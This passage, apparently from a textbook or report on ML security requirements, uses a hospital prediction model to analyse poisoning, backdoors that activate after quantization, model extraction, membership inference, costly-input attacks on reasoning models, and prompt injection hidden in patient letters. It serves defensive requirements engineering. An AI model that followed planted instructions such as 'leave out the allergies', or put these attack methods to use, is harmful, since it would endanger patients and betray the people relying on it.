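Suppose the hospital trains on 100,000 patient histories and each labeller handles 2,000. It could require that, if one labeller mislabels all 2,000, the retrained model still catches at least 95 per cent of deteriorations overall and at least 90 per cent in every age group.

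The clause about groups matters because an attacker may target one kind of patient, and a drop in accuracy for a small group barely affects the average. This clause may also be the hardest to satisfy. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that defence against poisoning aimed at a subpopulation is impossible in general. If tests show that the hospital can't meet the requirement for 2,000 histories, it can give each labeller fewer histories or have two people label each one, and then restate the requirement for the smaller number.

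### Pre-trained models and backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. In an example from Berghoff and colleagues, a network recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. The attacker has trained it on pictures that associate the note with the wrong answer. Ordinary test pictures contain no such note, so the network passes its tests.

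A network stores a backdoor in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so reviewers cannot look for it as they would in source code. One paper that Vassilev and colleagues discuss shows that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if every patient in the training data with a certain rhythm of readings was stable, the network will learn to associate that rhythm with stability, whether an attacker planted the pattern or it arose by chance.

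The attacker must be able to influence training and later get the trigger into an input. A supplier can influence training, as can anyone able to tamper with the supplier's data. Further training by the customer does not reliably remove the backdoor, because researchers have built backdoors that persist through it.

Customers may also create the dangerous version of a model by quantizing it, which means storing each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Engineers often do this to run a network on cheaper hardware. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared language models that behaved normally at full precision but maliciously after users had quantized them into a popular format. In one scenario, quantizing a model increased the rate at which it wrote insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points. A hospital that tested a supplier's model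 before quantizing it would therefore not have tested the version it used.

"The model shall contain no backdoor" is not a usable requirement, since no tester could confirm it. A narrower version specifies the triggers:

> In its deployed form, a model from [source] shall not change its output for more than [share] of inputs when someone adds any trigger of [kind and size].

If the sensors take a reading every five minutes, a day's series contains 288 readings for each measurement. The hospital could require that no fixed pattern of three readings cause the model to miss more than 2 per cent of the deteriorations it otherwise detects. This requirement does not cover longer patterns, and a search for short ones may miss some. Many methods for reconstructing triggers also assume that the trigger always appears in the same place.

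The hospital can add a requirement that does not depend on finding the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report advice to treat models as untrusted components and limit the harm their outputs can do. The requirement could state that a prediction of "stable" shall never cancel the alarm that a simple rule raises when a patient's heart rate stays above 130 for five minutes. A poisoned model could still fail to give an early warning, but the alarm would still sound.

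### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, someone sends many inputs to a model, records its outputs, and trains another network on these pairs to behave similarly. This harms the model's confidentiality even if the weights file never leaves the server. Competitors can also imitate ordinary software by observing what it does, but the outputs of a learned component can serve directly as training data for the copy.

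Attackers who query a model usually don't need an exact copy of it, or even one that behaves identically. A copy that agrees with the original most of the time may be good enough to sell and to practise evasion on. This limits the protection offered by the proofs that Vassilev and colleagues cite, which show that nobody can recover a model exactly from queries and that finding one with identical behaviour is computationally prohibitive in general. Researchers have also used carefully chosen queries to recover part of the internal structure of commercial language models, including one layer of weights up to certain symmetries.

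In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had extracted capabilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would not have been enough, so the requirement has to count the queries that one attacker can send through all their accounts:

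> Someone who sends up to [number] queries through up to [number] accounts, and sees [specified outputs], shall not be able to build a model that agrees with the original on more than [percentage] of [specified inputs].

The last share needs a baseline because most patients are stable on most days. A program that always predicted "stable" would agree with the hospital's network most of the time without copying anything. The hospital could require that if someone sees 5,000 predictions through ten staff accounts and trains a copy on them, the copy shall agree with the network at most five percentage points more often than a model they could have trained on public data.

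Whether the hospital needs an extraction requirement depends on what it would lose if someone copied the network. If it doesn't plan to sell the network, the main harm is that a copy makes evasion easier. If its evasion requirement already assumes that the attacker knows the weights, the hospital could then reasonably decide against a separate extraction requirement and record why.

### What the model reveals about its training data

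Networks tend to make smaller errors on the examples they learned from than on new ones. This allows membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record works out whether it was in the training set. The simplest method is to submit the record, measure the model's error and guess "yes" if the error is below a threshold. In more elaborate methods, the attacker trains other models with and without similar records to learn how the outputs differ. Some attacks work even when the model returns only a label.

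Developers can't always prevent memorisation without making the model less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that a network may have to memorise some training labels to reach nearly the best possible accuracy on new cases. Rare cases are a plausible example, since if the training data includes only one patient with an unusual disease, the network has little else to learn that disease from.

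Membership in a training set can itself be confidential. If a network was trained only on records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who confirms that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis. Membership in the hospital's general training set reveals less, though an insurer might still want to know that somebody had needed monitoring at home.

Evidence on how well the attack works is mixed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked language models with up to a billion weights. They found that strong attacks could succeed, but in practical settings they scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On this scale, a score of 0.7 means that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member 70 per cent of the time. Such an average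 can conceal a serious leak, because an attack that fails on most people may identify a few with near certainty. The requirement should therefore limit confident identifications:

> Someone with *[specified records]* and *[specified access]* to the model shall correctly identify no more than *[X%]* of the training records while wrongly identifying no more than *[Y%]* of other records as training records.

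The hospital might require that an insurer with a patient's complete readings and 1,000 queries correctly identify at most two in 1,000 training records while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 records from outside the training set. Guessing with the same false-identification rate would correctly identify about one in 1,000 training records, so this requirement lets the insurer do at most twice as well as chance.

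The same wording helps when a record has been erased but still influences the weights. The hospital can require that once it has erased a patient's record and updated the model, nobody shall be able to identify that record as a former training example at a rate above the limit. Retraining from scratch without the record gives the strongest assurance. Machine unlearning methods, which adjust the existing weights, are faster but give weaker guarantees.

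In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct information about the training data from the model. Early attacks on image classifiers produced a typical image for a category, such as a recognisable face for a named person, but not actual training pictures. Researchers with access to the weights later reconstructed training examples from some simple networks. In a related attack, the attacker starts with part of a person's record and infers a missing attribute.

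A requirement against inferring attributes also needs a baseline. If the network has correctly learned that a certain pattern of blood sugar usually means diabetes, anyone can use it to guess whether a person has diabetes, even if that person's record was not in the training set. The hospital cannot prevent that without making the network useless. But it can require that an attacker who knows a patient's age and heart rate be at most one percentage point more accurate at inferring the diagnosis when the patient's record was in the training set than when it was not.

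Differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated noise during training, limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, which limits both membership inference and reconstruction. It doesn't prevent model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model. It also doesn't reliably hide facts about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of patients who have HIV. A hospital that wants to keep such a fact secret needs a separate requirement for it.

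### Inputs that exhaust computation

An attacker can also choose inputs that make the model use an unusual amount of time or energy. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks and note that they need only black-box access. Ordinary programs have such inputs too, but a programmer can inspect a loop and work out when it ends. A language model usually stops writing when it produces an end marker, and it has learned from examples when to produce one.

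The danger has grown with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hid decoy problems in material that such models consulted. The models worked on the decoys before answering the user's question, which slowed them by a factor of up to 18 on one set of questions and up to 46 on another. The answers could still be correct, so a user might notice only the delay, and the operator might notice only a higher bill.

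> No request from *whom*, with input of up to *what size*, shall use more than *how many times* the computation of a typical request.

The hospital's prediction network takes a fixed number of readings and performs the same sequence of multiplications for every patient. No patient can make it run 46 times as long, so the hospital can record this as its reason for relying on the classical requirement to handle 200 requests a minute. The hospital would have to reconsider if it switched to a reasoning model whose running time varied between patients.

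### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose the hospital adds a language model that reads a patient's notes, letters from other clinics and messages from the phone app, then drafts a summary for the doctor. The developers' instructions and the patient's documents reach the model as one continuous text. If a letter contains the sentence "leave out the allergies", the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection.

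Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They could solve it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can mark the untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this behaviour is also learned, so an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

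In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later, and the user is often the victim. At a hospital, for example, the attacker doesn't need an account, only a way to get a document into a patient's file. Staff may not see the instructions if they are in white text on a white page. Researchers have demonstrated injections that leak private information, corrupt summaries, disable functions and, in email assistants, spread by making the model send the same instructions to the user's contacts.

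Defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its developer has prohibited. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A requirement should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they know the defence:

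> Text from [sources] shall not cause the model to take [actions], disclose [data] or change [outputs], even if the attacker knows the defences and tries up to [number] times.

The hospital can make the part about actions and disclosures absolute: nothing in a patient's file shall cause the system to disclose another patient's data or alter any record, however many times an attacker tries. It can meet this requirement by giving the summariser access to one file at a time, without write permission or an internet connection. The model may still follow the instructions in the malicious letter, but the surrounding software prevents it from reading other files or changing any record.

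Permissions cannot protect the summary itself, because the model has to read the letter to summarise it. Here the hospital needs a requirement with a numerical limit, for example that an attacker who knows the defences and tries 100 different letters shall succeed in removing an allergy from the summary at most once. The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that no current defence would meet this requirement. A safer requirement is that the doctor's screen shall always show the allergies directly from the patient's record, next to the model's summary.

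## Where the line between the two kinds falls

The requirement to show allergies directly from the patient's record is hard to classify. It constrains ordinary display software, but the hospital needs it only because a language model might leave an allergy out of a summary. An analyst could use any of three criteria to decide whether such a requirement is learning-specific:

- Interface: the attack uses the model's intended interface and exploits no software defect.
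- Patching: nobody can remove the weakness by changing code.
- Rewriting: the requirement would vanish if programmers replaced the network with hand-written code.

The interface criterion reflects how attacks on models differ from ordinary hacking. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, observes that someone who attacks a model directly is using it as intended, "albeit for unintended purposes". This also creates a legal difficulty, because many provisions of the main US anti-hacking statute apply only to people who gain "unauthorized access" to a computer. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, point out that many attacks on models do not require such access.

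Their report, which summarises a workshop of security, machine learning and legal experts, also supports the patching criterion. Fixing a weakness in a model may require expensive retraining and lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and sometimes developers can find no fix. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, found another obstacle in deployed systems with millions of users. Other code relied on the models' outputs following a particular distribution, so engineers could not simply swap in a corrected model, and known weaknesses often persisted for long periods.

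The rewriting criterion is closest to the definition of a learning-specific requirement as one that exists because behaviour came from data.

### Hard cases

In the table, "yes" means that the case is learning-specific by that criterion.

| Case | Interface | Patching | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the weights file | No | No | No |
| Someone copies the model through queries | Yes | Yes | Partly |
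| An attacker hacks a database and poisons the training data | No | Partly | Partly |
| An attacker poisons public web pages that developers collect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weights file runs malicious code on loading | No | No | No |
| An attacker floods the service with requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| An attacker sends a single costly input | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A user tricks a program into misusing its permissions | Yes | No | No |
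| A letter contains instructions that a language model follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jaal and Bahsi put theft of the model file under conventional threats and copying by queries under adversarial ones. The rewriting criterion supports this only in part, because people can copy hand-written programs through their answers too. Suppose the hospital's program multiplied each of ten readings by a fixed number and added the results to a constant:

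score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Anyone who can submit arbitrary readings and see exact scores can recover the program with eleven queries. Submitting ten zeros gives b, and setting one reading at a time to 1 gives each w after subtracting b. This program is much easier to copy than a network, so some limit on queries would still be needed after the rewriting. Learning also gives an attacker a way to copy a complicated model without understanding it.

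Two requirements address poisoning through a hacked database. The requirement that only labelling staff may change labels is classical, since it would apply equally to billing codes. The requirement that the trained model tolerate a certain number of wrong labels is learning-specific. Patching the database keeps the attacker out, but the false labels continue to affect the model until the data team corrects them and retrains it. A company that trains a language model on public web pages can't rely on restricting who may change the data, because anyone may publish a web page. It has to depend on the model's tolerance of bad data and on its own choice of sources.

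Analysts should therefore classify requirements rather than attacks. Jaal and Bahsi call an attack "conventional" if it replaces a whole model in the registry and "adversarial" if it alters the model's behaviour. In their account, the attacker can do either by exploiting weak access control at the registry, so a single requirement restricting who may write to the registry would guard against both.

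A weights file that runs code when loaded is a classical weakness, even though only learned models have weights. The attack doesn't involve anything the network learned, and the hospital can remove the weakness by changing the file format. The result under the rewriting criterion depends on how the requirement is worded. "Loading weights shall not execute code" would no longer apply without the weights, while "opening a data file from outside shall not execute code" still would. An analyst should test the more general wording, because otherwise any requirement could be made learning-specific by mentioning the model.

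An ordinary bug can also have the same effect as evasion. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) started with a picture in which OpenCV, a widely used vision library, detected a face. They used a fuzzing tool, which repeatedly alters an input and looks for crashes, and made the program crash whenever it found no face. The tool produced a picture that still clearly showed a face but in which OpenCV found none. The cause was a bug in the image-rendering code. A hand-written face detector that used the same code could have failed too, so the requirement to render images correctly is classical. The researchers found seven bugs in four pieces of software, and attackers could have exploited six of them.

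The interface and patching criteria are too broad, because they would class flooding as learning-specific. Each request in a flood may be legitimate, and no patch gives a server unlimited capacity, but attackers were flooding servers long before deep learning. A sponge attack, which uses a single input that takes a lot of computation to process, is a mixed case. Ordinary programs have such inputs too, and developers can cap a reasoning model's computation as they would cap a slow loop, but the cap will also cut off honest users who ask hard questions.

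### The confused deputy and prompt injection

The classical counterpart of indirect prompt injection is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

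The user had used the intended interface. The debugging code was correct when programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. This classical attack would be learning-specific by the interface criterion.

Engineers can remove the compiler's confused-deputy weakness, unlike prompt injection. Hardy's solution was for users to hand the compiler a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user without access to the billing file has no such token to hand over. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies because they do not distinguish instructions from data. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should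 instead limit the damage.

David C endorses a proposal that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. When the hospital's summariser reads a letter from an outside clinic, for example, it should not be able to do anything the clinic could not do itself. Hardy could have written the same requirement for the compiler. Prompt injection therefore leads to both a classical requirement about permissions and a learning-specific one about the summary.

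### Which criterion to use

The rewriting criterion gives the most sensible results, but it relies on an imaginary program. Nobody knows how to write rules that predict deterioration as well as the network does, so the hand-written version would be cruder and might have similar weaknesses. Spam filters are an example. According to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), researchers at the security company Barracuda identified more than a million fraudulent emails that used hidden harmless text to get past both traditional and AI-based filters. A requirement to catch such emails would still apply after the rewriting, because nobody has an exact definition of a fraudulent email, whether the filter is hand-written or trained.

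Musser and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about attacks. Someone wearing sunglasses in front of a facial recognition system may be attacking it by trying to avoid recognition, or may just be dressing for the weather. Musser and colleagues do not regard weaknesses in deep learning models as different in kind from other vulnerabilities. That seems right for borderline cases, but it is still useful to know which requirements depend on learned behaviour.

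The other two criteria help with later decisions. If an attack uses the intended interface, stricter permissions alone will not stop it without shutting out legitimate users. If nobody can patch the weakness, the hospital needs a plan for operating with it.

The requirement to show allergies directly from the record is learning-specific by the rewriting criterion, because a hand-written program that copied the allergy field into the summary would not need it. Ordinary code can still meet the requirement, and a tester can give a yes-or-no answer on whether it does, so the type of requirement does not determine the type of control.

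### How one breach enables another

A learning-specific requirement often depends on a classical one. In the notation W, S ⊢ R, suppose R is that a patient who does not know the weights can rarely fool the network. W then includes the assumption that the weights have not leaked, which a classical requirement is supposed to ensure. If someone steals the weights, the patient may be able to fool the network more often, even though the network itself is unchanged. Evtimov and colleagues note that having the weights makes strictly stronger attacks possible.

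Leaked queries can undermine a requirement in the same way. Jaal and Bahsi describe an attacker who eavesdrops on the connection to the model and uses the queries and predictions to build a substitute model on which to practise evasion. The hospital's extraction requirement assumed that someone sees 5,000 predictions through ten staff accounts. If the network makes an hourly prediction for each of 1,000 patients, one week's log contains 168,000 predictions with their inputs. Anyone who copies that log has more than 33 times as many examples without sending any queries.

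Classical security can also depend on the security of a learned model. For example, a fraudulent email that evades a learned filter can trick a data scientist into revealing a password, which gives the attacker access to the training data.

### What separate teams would miss

Suppose the hospital's security team identifies the classical requirements and its data scientists identify the learning-specific ones. The security team treats the prediction log as medical data, so it requires that patients' names be removed before a support contractor may read it. The data scientists limit queries to make the network harder to copy. Both decisions are reasonable, but the log still gives the contractor 168,000 examples to train a copy on. The query limit should also count predictions people read in logs, but neither team has a reason to write that requirement.

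Separate teams can also overlook the code between models. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from how ordinary code combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next had to process data it wasn't designed for. At the hospital, one model might discard faulty sensor readings before another predicts deterioration. The data scientists could test each model and the security team could review the code without anyone requiring the pair to handle a faulty reading that the first model missed.

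Joint work can also reveal simpler defences. Even with full knowledge of the system, the attackers in that study rarely succeeded on the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop processing inputs from someone who submits several wrong ones. The lockout is a classical control, but setting its threshold requires knowing how often the model classes honest inputs as wrong.

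Participants in Musser and colleagues' workshop did not think AI vulnerabilities justified a separate set of processes, but they cautioned organisations against handing the work to existing security teams without extra training. This is expert opinion, and the evidence from Evtimov and colleagues comes from one organisation. The log example holds without survey evidence, because two lists of requirements can each be sound under assumptions that the other breaks. The hospital should have both groups work through the same description of the system and label the requirements afterwards.

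### Whether the distinction helps

Labelling requirements as classical or learning-specific helps an organisation see what expertise it lacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) warns that people who do not distinguish machine learning security from general IT security may overestimate established measures. For example, a hospital with good encryption and strict permissions could easily believe it had dealt with evasion. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) adds that traditional assessments often overlook attackers who want to manipulate a model's outputs rather than take over a computer. The labels also expose gaps in standards that cover only one kind of requirement, and they may help practitioners who do not clearly distinguish the two, such as those interviewed for *Industrial practitioners'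 mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022).

A separate category risks drawing attention to exotic attacks at the expense of likely ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for this concern. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate gradients to find the most damaging change to an input, and much of the research on evasion relies on this method. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved such calculations. The phishing pages that evaded a commercial detector by cropping and blurring images come from the same study. Most of the other pages that the detector could not classify with confidence simply differed from anything in its training data.

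They also describe Facebook's spam detection system, whose early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The result takes time to appear and reflects several layers, so a spammer cannot easily learn how the network responded. An attack that works on an isolated model may fail against this system.

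Researchers usually measure how hard an attack is by counting queries, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Requirements that specify a number of queries also leave out human effort, and a patient attacker and a hurried one may have very different limits.

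The incident search is the weakest part of the argument. Musser and colleagues point out that the database relies on public reports and mostly covers failures and misuse rather than deliberate manipulation of models. Many security teams also lack the expertise to recognise such an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues end their conference slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

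Later work has supported the narrow claim about gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still considers gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it freely. But attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. The million emails with hidden text used an even simpler trick and still evaded learned filters. The evidence therefore supports writing evasion requirements around simple, low-effort changes rather than omitting them.

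Schneier's 2020 essay extends the concern to the whole category. Schneier expects most attackers to go through conventional software, just as they rarely break the mathematics of encryption because everything around it is weaker. Someone who wants a road sign system to misread stop signs could hack the computer and swap two labels. Schneier also argues that stealing a model by hacking is easier than copying it through queries. The campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026 is an exception, since the companies it named used millions of queries. One possible reason, given in Schneier's essay, is that querying a model is safer than breaking into a computer and may scale better.

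Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that defenders compare threats by the resources an attacker would need, including labour. For the hospital, the contractor who can upload and release a model and the patient who walks about before a measurement both rank near the top. An outsider who calculates the worst possible 5 per cent shift ranks much lower, unless the weights have leaked.

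## Stating a learning-specific requirement so that it can be checked

The patient who walks about before a measurement is one of the hospital's highest-ranked threats, so the hospital needs a requirement that a tester can check against that patient. But the network has no written specification for the S in W, S ⊢ R, so a tester who sees the network's answer change after the walk needs another standard to decide which answer was wrong.

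### The missing specification

"Pedestrian" is a common example of a concept that is hard to specify. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing it with "person" includes them, but also includes the passengers of other cars. Defining a pedestrian by body parts does not help either because, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, a rule about legs, arms, a torso and a head relies on four more concepts that nobody can specify. A cardiologist who tried to define an abnormal heart rhythm for every sensor and every patient would have similar trouble with "beat" and "regular".

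Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that engineers can still formalise some other properties, for example that small changes to a picture do not change its classification. Such properties serve as substitutes for S. They constrain the network without requiring a definition of a pedestrian or a deterioration, but each leaves out part of S.

### Data in place of a definition

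One familiar substitute is a data set with thresholds. According to the white paper, a data set that serves as part of a specification should be correct, complete and consistent, like any other part. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose that the developer and the customer agree on the test data at the start. Their example for a driving system sets each condition's share of the test data and the performance the network must reach under that condition.

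| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians recognised | Vehicles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The hospital could write a similar table for age groups, sensor brands, and patients at rest or just after exercise. It could also require two doctors to label each test case independently. A tester can check these requirements by counting, before anyone trains a network.

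Good data does not guarantee good behaviour, though. One practitioner interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described setting requirements on sensors, then on data, then on the precision of labels, all of which "somehow should influence the model accuracy", and warned that a slight flaw can completely degrade the system. An attacker also has no reason to keep to the shares in the table. Kuwajima and colleagues accept that test data cannot measure robustness, and suggest generating altered inputs around each test case.

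### Small changes to an input

Local robustness is the most common formal property of this kind. A network f is locally robust at an input x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far the altered input x′ is from the original input x. Researchers often measure this distance as the largest change to any single number in the input, so ε = 0.05 lets an attacker change every number by up to 0.05.

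The formula needs no definition of deterioration because it compares the network's answers only with each other. A network that wrongly calls a patient stable is therefore locally robust at that patient's readings if it gives the same answer after every small change. A useful network can't be locally robust everywhere, because a tester could get from a healthy patient's readings to a dying patient's in steps smaller than ε, and if no step changed the answer, both patients would get the same one. The requirement therefore has to list the inputs at which it applies, usually those in a test set.

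Robust accuracy brings in the right answers. It is the share of cases that the network still gets right after the worst permitted change:

P₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here x is a random test case, y is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change. A network that always answers "stable" now fails for every patient who deteriorates.

Testers rarely know what happens for every δ. They usually run a particular attack, a program that searches for a damaging change, and report the accuracy that remains. If the search misses a change that works, the reported accuracy is too high. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 published defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than reported. As a check, they note that a network should not do better against a stronger attacker, so if its accuracy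 is higher against attackers who know its weights than against those who don't, the search has probably got stuck.

The requirement "at least 90 per cent accuracy under attack A" is easy to test, but passing the test is evidence only about attack A. The hospital can make A the minimum attack to test against and require a new test whenever someone publishes a stronger one.

### What a person can still recognise

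The value of ε is arbitrary unless something outside the network determines it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to determine it. If a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's.

The researchers measured each change by how much visible quality the picture lost, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1. About 2,000 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. For each of eight alterations, including frost, blur and brightness, the researchers found the level at which human performance dropped significantly. With frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91.

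The network must meet two requirements when pictures are altered within the range that people tolerate. Its accuracy on the altered pictures must be at least its accuracy on the originals, and its answers must match its answers to the originals as often as they do when the alteration is minimal. A tester can check the second requirement, consistency, without knowing the right answers. This check also detects networks that keep their accuracy only because they gain as many correct answers as they lose.

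None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. That sounds worse than it is. When they added random noise to the pictures, the accuracy of one well-known network, ResNet50, fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the upper end of the estimate had to be zero or less:

0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45

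A network whose accuracy had not fallen at all would fail this test 95 times in 100, so the requirement needs a margin. If it had allowed a fall of two percentage points, ResNet50 would have passed.

The researchers also chose random alterations, like those weather might cause, and did not search for the most damaging ones. Their thresholds apply only to pictures similar to the ones they used. On a set of much lower-resolution images, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61.

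The hospital could run the same experiment by showing experienced nurses original and altered readings. This would give a defensible ε for deteriorations nurses can recognise, but not for those only the network detects.

### Whether real attackers make small changes

Gilmer and colleagues object that research on small changes to inputs mostly describes attackers who do not exist. They looked for a real system whose attacker had to make an unnoticeable change and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because their viewers will tolerate the cropping. Spammers can build an image from scratch, so it does not have to resemble an original.

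The usual distance measures also poorly reflect what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes many of its pixel values a lot, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. At the hospital, a sensor clock that runs five minutes fast would shift every reading one place along the series, which would also change many of the values a lot while hardly anyone noticed.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how little protection a small ε can give. They attacked the best available defence for a network that reads handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its permitted range of changes. When they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the network got every digit wrong. In a second attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

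An attacker may not need to change the input at all. Any network with a non-zero error rate will sometimes fail on an ordinary input, and the attacker can wait for that. Many defences against small changes increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which shortens the wait.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this. He argues that for security the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A single calculated step finds an error in most undefended networks, even though the inputs it produces are a tiny share of all inputs. He also defends the study of small changes as basic research that may help security later. He and others had introduced it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to realistic attacks, but according to the paper, the solutions seem not to have done so.

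*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that robustness to small changes has a natural mathematical formulation, whereas "detect everything that matters to the driver's decision" does not. This is a practical reason to include local robustness among the tests, but it does not justify defining the attacker as someone who can make only small changes.

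A limit on the size of changes is more realistic for the hospital than for a stop sign, because a patient can raise their heart rate only so far by walking. But the patient could also put the sensor on a healthy relative. No value of ε covers that substitution, so it needs a separate requirement, perhaps that the system detect a change of wearer.

### Limits on what an attacker can learn

Requirements about privacy compare two networks, one trained with a patient's record and one without it. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, makes the comparison exact. Let M be the training algorithm, D and D′ two training sets that differ in one record, and O any set of networks that training could produce. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

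P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every such D, D′ and O. This ε has nothing to do with the size of a change to an input. A smaller value means that the record makes less difference, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

The definition limits membership inference directly. Let O contain the networks from which an attacker would conclude that the patient's record was in the training set. The left side is then the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR) and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

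TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The hospital wanted to ensure that an insurer could identify no more than two in 1,000 training records while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 other records. If δ is negligible, differential privacy guarantees this when e^ε is at most 2, which means an ε of about 0.69 or less. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000. Multiplying that by the false-positive rate of 0.001 gives a limit of about 3 on the true-positive rate, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 1.

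The hospital could instead run known attacks and measure the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. This may let it use less noise and keep more accuracy, but the result applies only to the attacks it ran. The measurement also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 records from outside the training set, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 is a single false positive, and one more doubles the rate. With 100,000 records, the same rate is 100 false positives, so the estimate is much more stable.

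Both approaches depend on what counts as a record. If a patient contributes 30 daily series and the hospital protects each one separately, the patient's overall protection is much weaker.

A query budget limits the number of attempts an attacker can make. For example, a requirement might state that no tested attack shall succeed in more than 5 per cent of cases within 1,000 queries. The budget should reflect how many attempts the system allows. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone after one prohibited upload, in which case a very small budget would be realistic. The budget doesn't count work that attackers do elsewhere, such as practising on a copy of the network.

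### Turning "resist tampered readings" into a test

Suppose the hospital's first draft is "the model shall resist tampered readings". The table lists the questions a tester would have to ask. The answers add detail to the hospital's earlier evasion requirement and use the same placeholder numbers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who tampers? | A patient or carer, whom the tester assumes to know the weights |
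| What can they change? | One day's series: 288 readings of each of three measurements, or 864 numbers |
| By how much? | Up to 5 per cent each, in any combination that a body and a sensor can produce |
| What must still happen? | Staff receive an alert |
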